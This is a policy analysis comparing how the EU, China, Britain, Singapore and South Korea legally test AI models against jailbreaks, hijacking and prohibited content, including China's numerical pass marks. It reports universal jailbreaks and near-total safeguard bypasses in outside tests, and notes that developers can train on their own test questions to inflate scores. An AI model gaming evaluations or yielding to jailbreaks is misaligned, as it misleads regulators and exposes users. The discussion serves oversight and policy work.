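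*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand that testers get a model's parameters, its source code, the computers that run it, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did, which keeps the developer from training on the test questions. But the 2026 test accidents showed why somebody needs to watch agents as they run, so with that logging off, the Commission's testers would need their own monitoring.

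Outside experts can do the testing for the Commission. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify experts who have had such a contract. The most experienced private testers often work for developers, so a strict approach would exclude many of them.

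A test could lead to an order to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, or to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the act. A universal jailbreak alone may not be enough, because the act does not specify how many hours safeguards must hold. The Commission would have to argue that the developer's precautions were inadequate.

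The amendments also make the AI Office responsible for testing some high-risk systems before sale. The tests cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or that form part of a very large online platform, if the law already requires an outside assessment. Notified bodies will carry out the tests and the developer will pay. The tests will probably affect few systems because, among the high-risk uses the act lists directly, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessment. The rule for companies that build on their own models also excludes AI in regulated products.

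### A ban that depends on safeguards

European law now gives jailbreak tests more direct legal force in one narrow area. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can cover a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Tests that repeatedly get past the safeguards would therefore be evidence that the product is illegal.

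The European Parliament and Council expect these measures to reflect the state of the art and to account for foreseeable attempts to get round them, but they set no failure rate. They also say the ban on abuse material shouldn't prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance, where national law permits it. Legislators could use the same approach for other kinds of misuse by making it illegal to sell a system whose dangerous behaviour is reproducible and reasonably preventable. Courts would then have to decide what is reasonable, relying heavily on expert testers.

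### China's numbers

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, comes closer to setting a pass mark. It took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that its requirements are specific.

| Subject | Minimum check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
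| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data | People check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Backdoors | Review of technical plans and training records | Plans and records exist |
| Malicious inputs, such as injection attacks | Review of monitoring plans and logs | Plans and logs exist |

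The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, but the government's 2023 rules on generative AI give it force. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which covers an earlier draft, explains that those rules govern AI services directly and that the requirements add practical detail. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's security and file with the regulator, in practice before launch. A company with poor results would have trouble completing the filing, so the recommended standard works much like a mandatory one. The rules do not cover services that a company uses only internally.

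The sample is large enough to limit the effect of luck. In a check of 1,000 questions, a model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of scoring at least 90%, while a model at 92% would have about a 99% chance. But a model can have a high average despite a serious failure. In a bank of 2,000 questions with 50 on each of the main risks, it could fail every question on four of those risks and still score 90%.

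The developer also controls much of the test. It can build its own question bank, which it must update at least once a month. The standard encourages developers to use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. The assessment method doesn't require them to keep training questions separate from those in the final check, so a high score may partly reflect practice on the same questions. Officials can ask their own questions during filing, which would help catch a developer that had prepared only for its own bank.

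### Is the Chinese standard about security?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The standard's own English title uses "security", but CSET's translation mostly uses "safety" because the text is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate attacks.

Much of the numerical testing concerns content control. The 31 risks include subverting state power, harming the national image, discrimination and breaches of privacy. None specifically covers helping users break into computers or make weapons, although broader risks such as endangering national security could include some of those answers. A chatbot that avoids forbidden political subjects could therefore do well on the test and still be easy to hijack.

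The standard requires developers to look for backdoors, audit their software for vulnerabilities and monitor inputs for attacks. They must also separate the computers they use for training from those that run the public service, and reassess a model after an important update. These measures could make a service safer, but an assessor checks most of them by reading documents, and nobody has to measure how many attacks succeed.

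The available tests show little sign of better resistance to misuse. DeepSeek is listed as a drafter of the standard, yet low-skilled attackers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards almost every time in FAR.AI's test. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well in CAISI's test, but nobody has shown that the standard was the reason. Both models were tested abroad, and a registered service in China may have extra filters. The most useful comparison would test the same services before and after November 2025, using attacks their developers hadn't seen.

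CSET also doubts that China can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because developers compete fiercely and release new models often. A question bank updated monthly can keep up with the models better than a certificate that takes two years. But officials would need many skilled staff to check that every company keeps adding difficult questions.

### Britain: skilled testers without legal powers

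UK AISI still has no statutory powers, although the new Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful AI models. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, introduced a bill to create a new AI authority in March 2025, but such bills rarely pass without government support. The government's November 2025 cyber security bill covered essential services, data centres and their suppliers, but not how well AI models resist attack.

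Legal powers would make the institute's access depend less on goodwill. They might not have prevented the 17-day interruption in September 2026, because American developers would have had to choose between a British law and a White House request. Britain could make testing a condition of sale, but companies might then launch there later. Compulsory access could also make developers less open with testers about known weaknesses, as it could in the United States.

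Britain has made parts of a security standard binding before. In 2018 the government published a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer products such as cameras and toys. ETSI turned it into a technical specification in 2019 and a European standard in 2020. In April 2024, about five and a half years after the code appeared, a British law made a few of the code's provisions compulsory, including a ban on easily guessable default passwords. ETSI has already turned the AI security code into a technical specification and then a European standard, so Parliament could make parts of it compulsory in the same way.

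Security tests would be harder to write into law for AI than for connected products. An inspector can quickly check whether every camera leaves the factory with the same password, but testing whether an AI agent can be hijacked takes skilled attackers and an agreed limit on how often they can succeed. Parliament could start with duties that are easier to check, such as having a channel for reporting vulnerabilities and promising security updates for a stated period. The law on connected products already includes both.

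### Singapore and South Korea

Singapore offers voluntary testing tools. In 2022 it introduced AI Verify, a toolkit for checking AI systems against accepted principles. Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, followed in 2024 and lets companies run benchmarks and red-teaming attacks on language models. Neither tool determines whether a system complies with the law, but companies can show the results to customers or use them to improve their products.

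In 2025 Singapore also ran a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The government used what it learned to draft a starter kit of recommended tests, which covers data leaks and malicious prompts. No European facility has documented as clear a link between practical testing and official guidance, and Singapore established it within months. But participation is voluntary, and companies with the weakest products have the least reason to take part.

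South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is a fairly light law. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet some further criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate and order corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), very little for a large developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

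The Korean act also uses government purchasing to encourage certification. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, for example in health care or hiring, should try to get it certified, and public bodies must give certified products priority when they buy such systems. A good test result can therefore win a company sales, which may be a stronger incentive than the fine for a supplier that depends on public contracts.

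### Speed, openness and legal force

The arrangements differ most in who sets the pass mark and who can act on a failure.

| Place and subject | Who normally tests | Who sets the pass mark | What a bad result can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider | The provider, until a standard sets one | No lawful sale, withdrawal or a fine, once the duties apply |
| EU, general-purpose models | The developer, or the AI Office if it investigates | No fixed mark | Orders to reduce risks, withdrawal or a fine |
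| China, public generative AI | The developer, with possible official checks | The national standard | Trouble filing, and so a delayed or blocked launch |
| United Kingdom, frontier models | UK AISI and the developer | No fixed mark | Whatever the developer decides |
| Singapore, voluntary tools | The company or a firm it hires | No fixed mark | Whatever the company decides |
| South Korea, largest systems | The developer | The developer | An order to correct the problem and a small fine |

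Among jurisdictions with a numerical test, China moved fastest. Its standards committee published a technical document in February 2024, and the national standard based on it was in force 21 months later. The EU still had no harmonised cybersecurity standard for AI three and a half years after asking for one. This is partly because many national bodies must agree on European drafts, and partly because measuring resistance to attackers who keep changing their methods is harder than counting forbidden answers to a list of questions.

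A faster process can also be more open. Anyone can download the Chinese standard for free, while DIN charges at least €149.80 for the European draft. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The EU is more open about results. Chinese developers have published safety results for very few of their models, even though they must test services they offer to the public. When the EU's AI Office finds that a system it supervises breaks the act, it must publish its decision, including the company's name and any penalty.

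Legally binding tests take longer to write and change because companies need to know what they must do before a court can punish them for not doing it. The EU took less than eight months to pass a law postponing its duties for high-risk AI, far less time than the standards bodies have spent on the technical details. Britain and Singapore can change their tests at any time because a company that fails one faces no legal decision it could appeal.

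China's combination of a fixed pass mark and changing questions could reduce this conflict. A European standard might set the limit on successful hijacking attacks and require new test attacks every month, so regulators wouldn't need to amend it whenever attackers invented a new one. To avoid the main weakness of the Chinese approach, an independent body would have to write the attacks and keep them from the developer until the test. The planned EU testing structures could do this, and so could UK AISI if it agreed to share attacks with European authorities.
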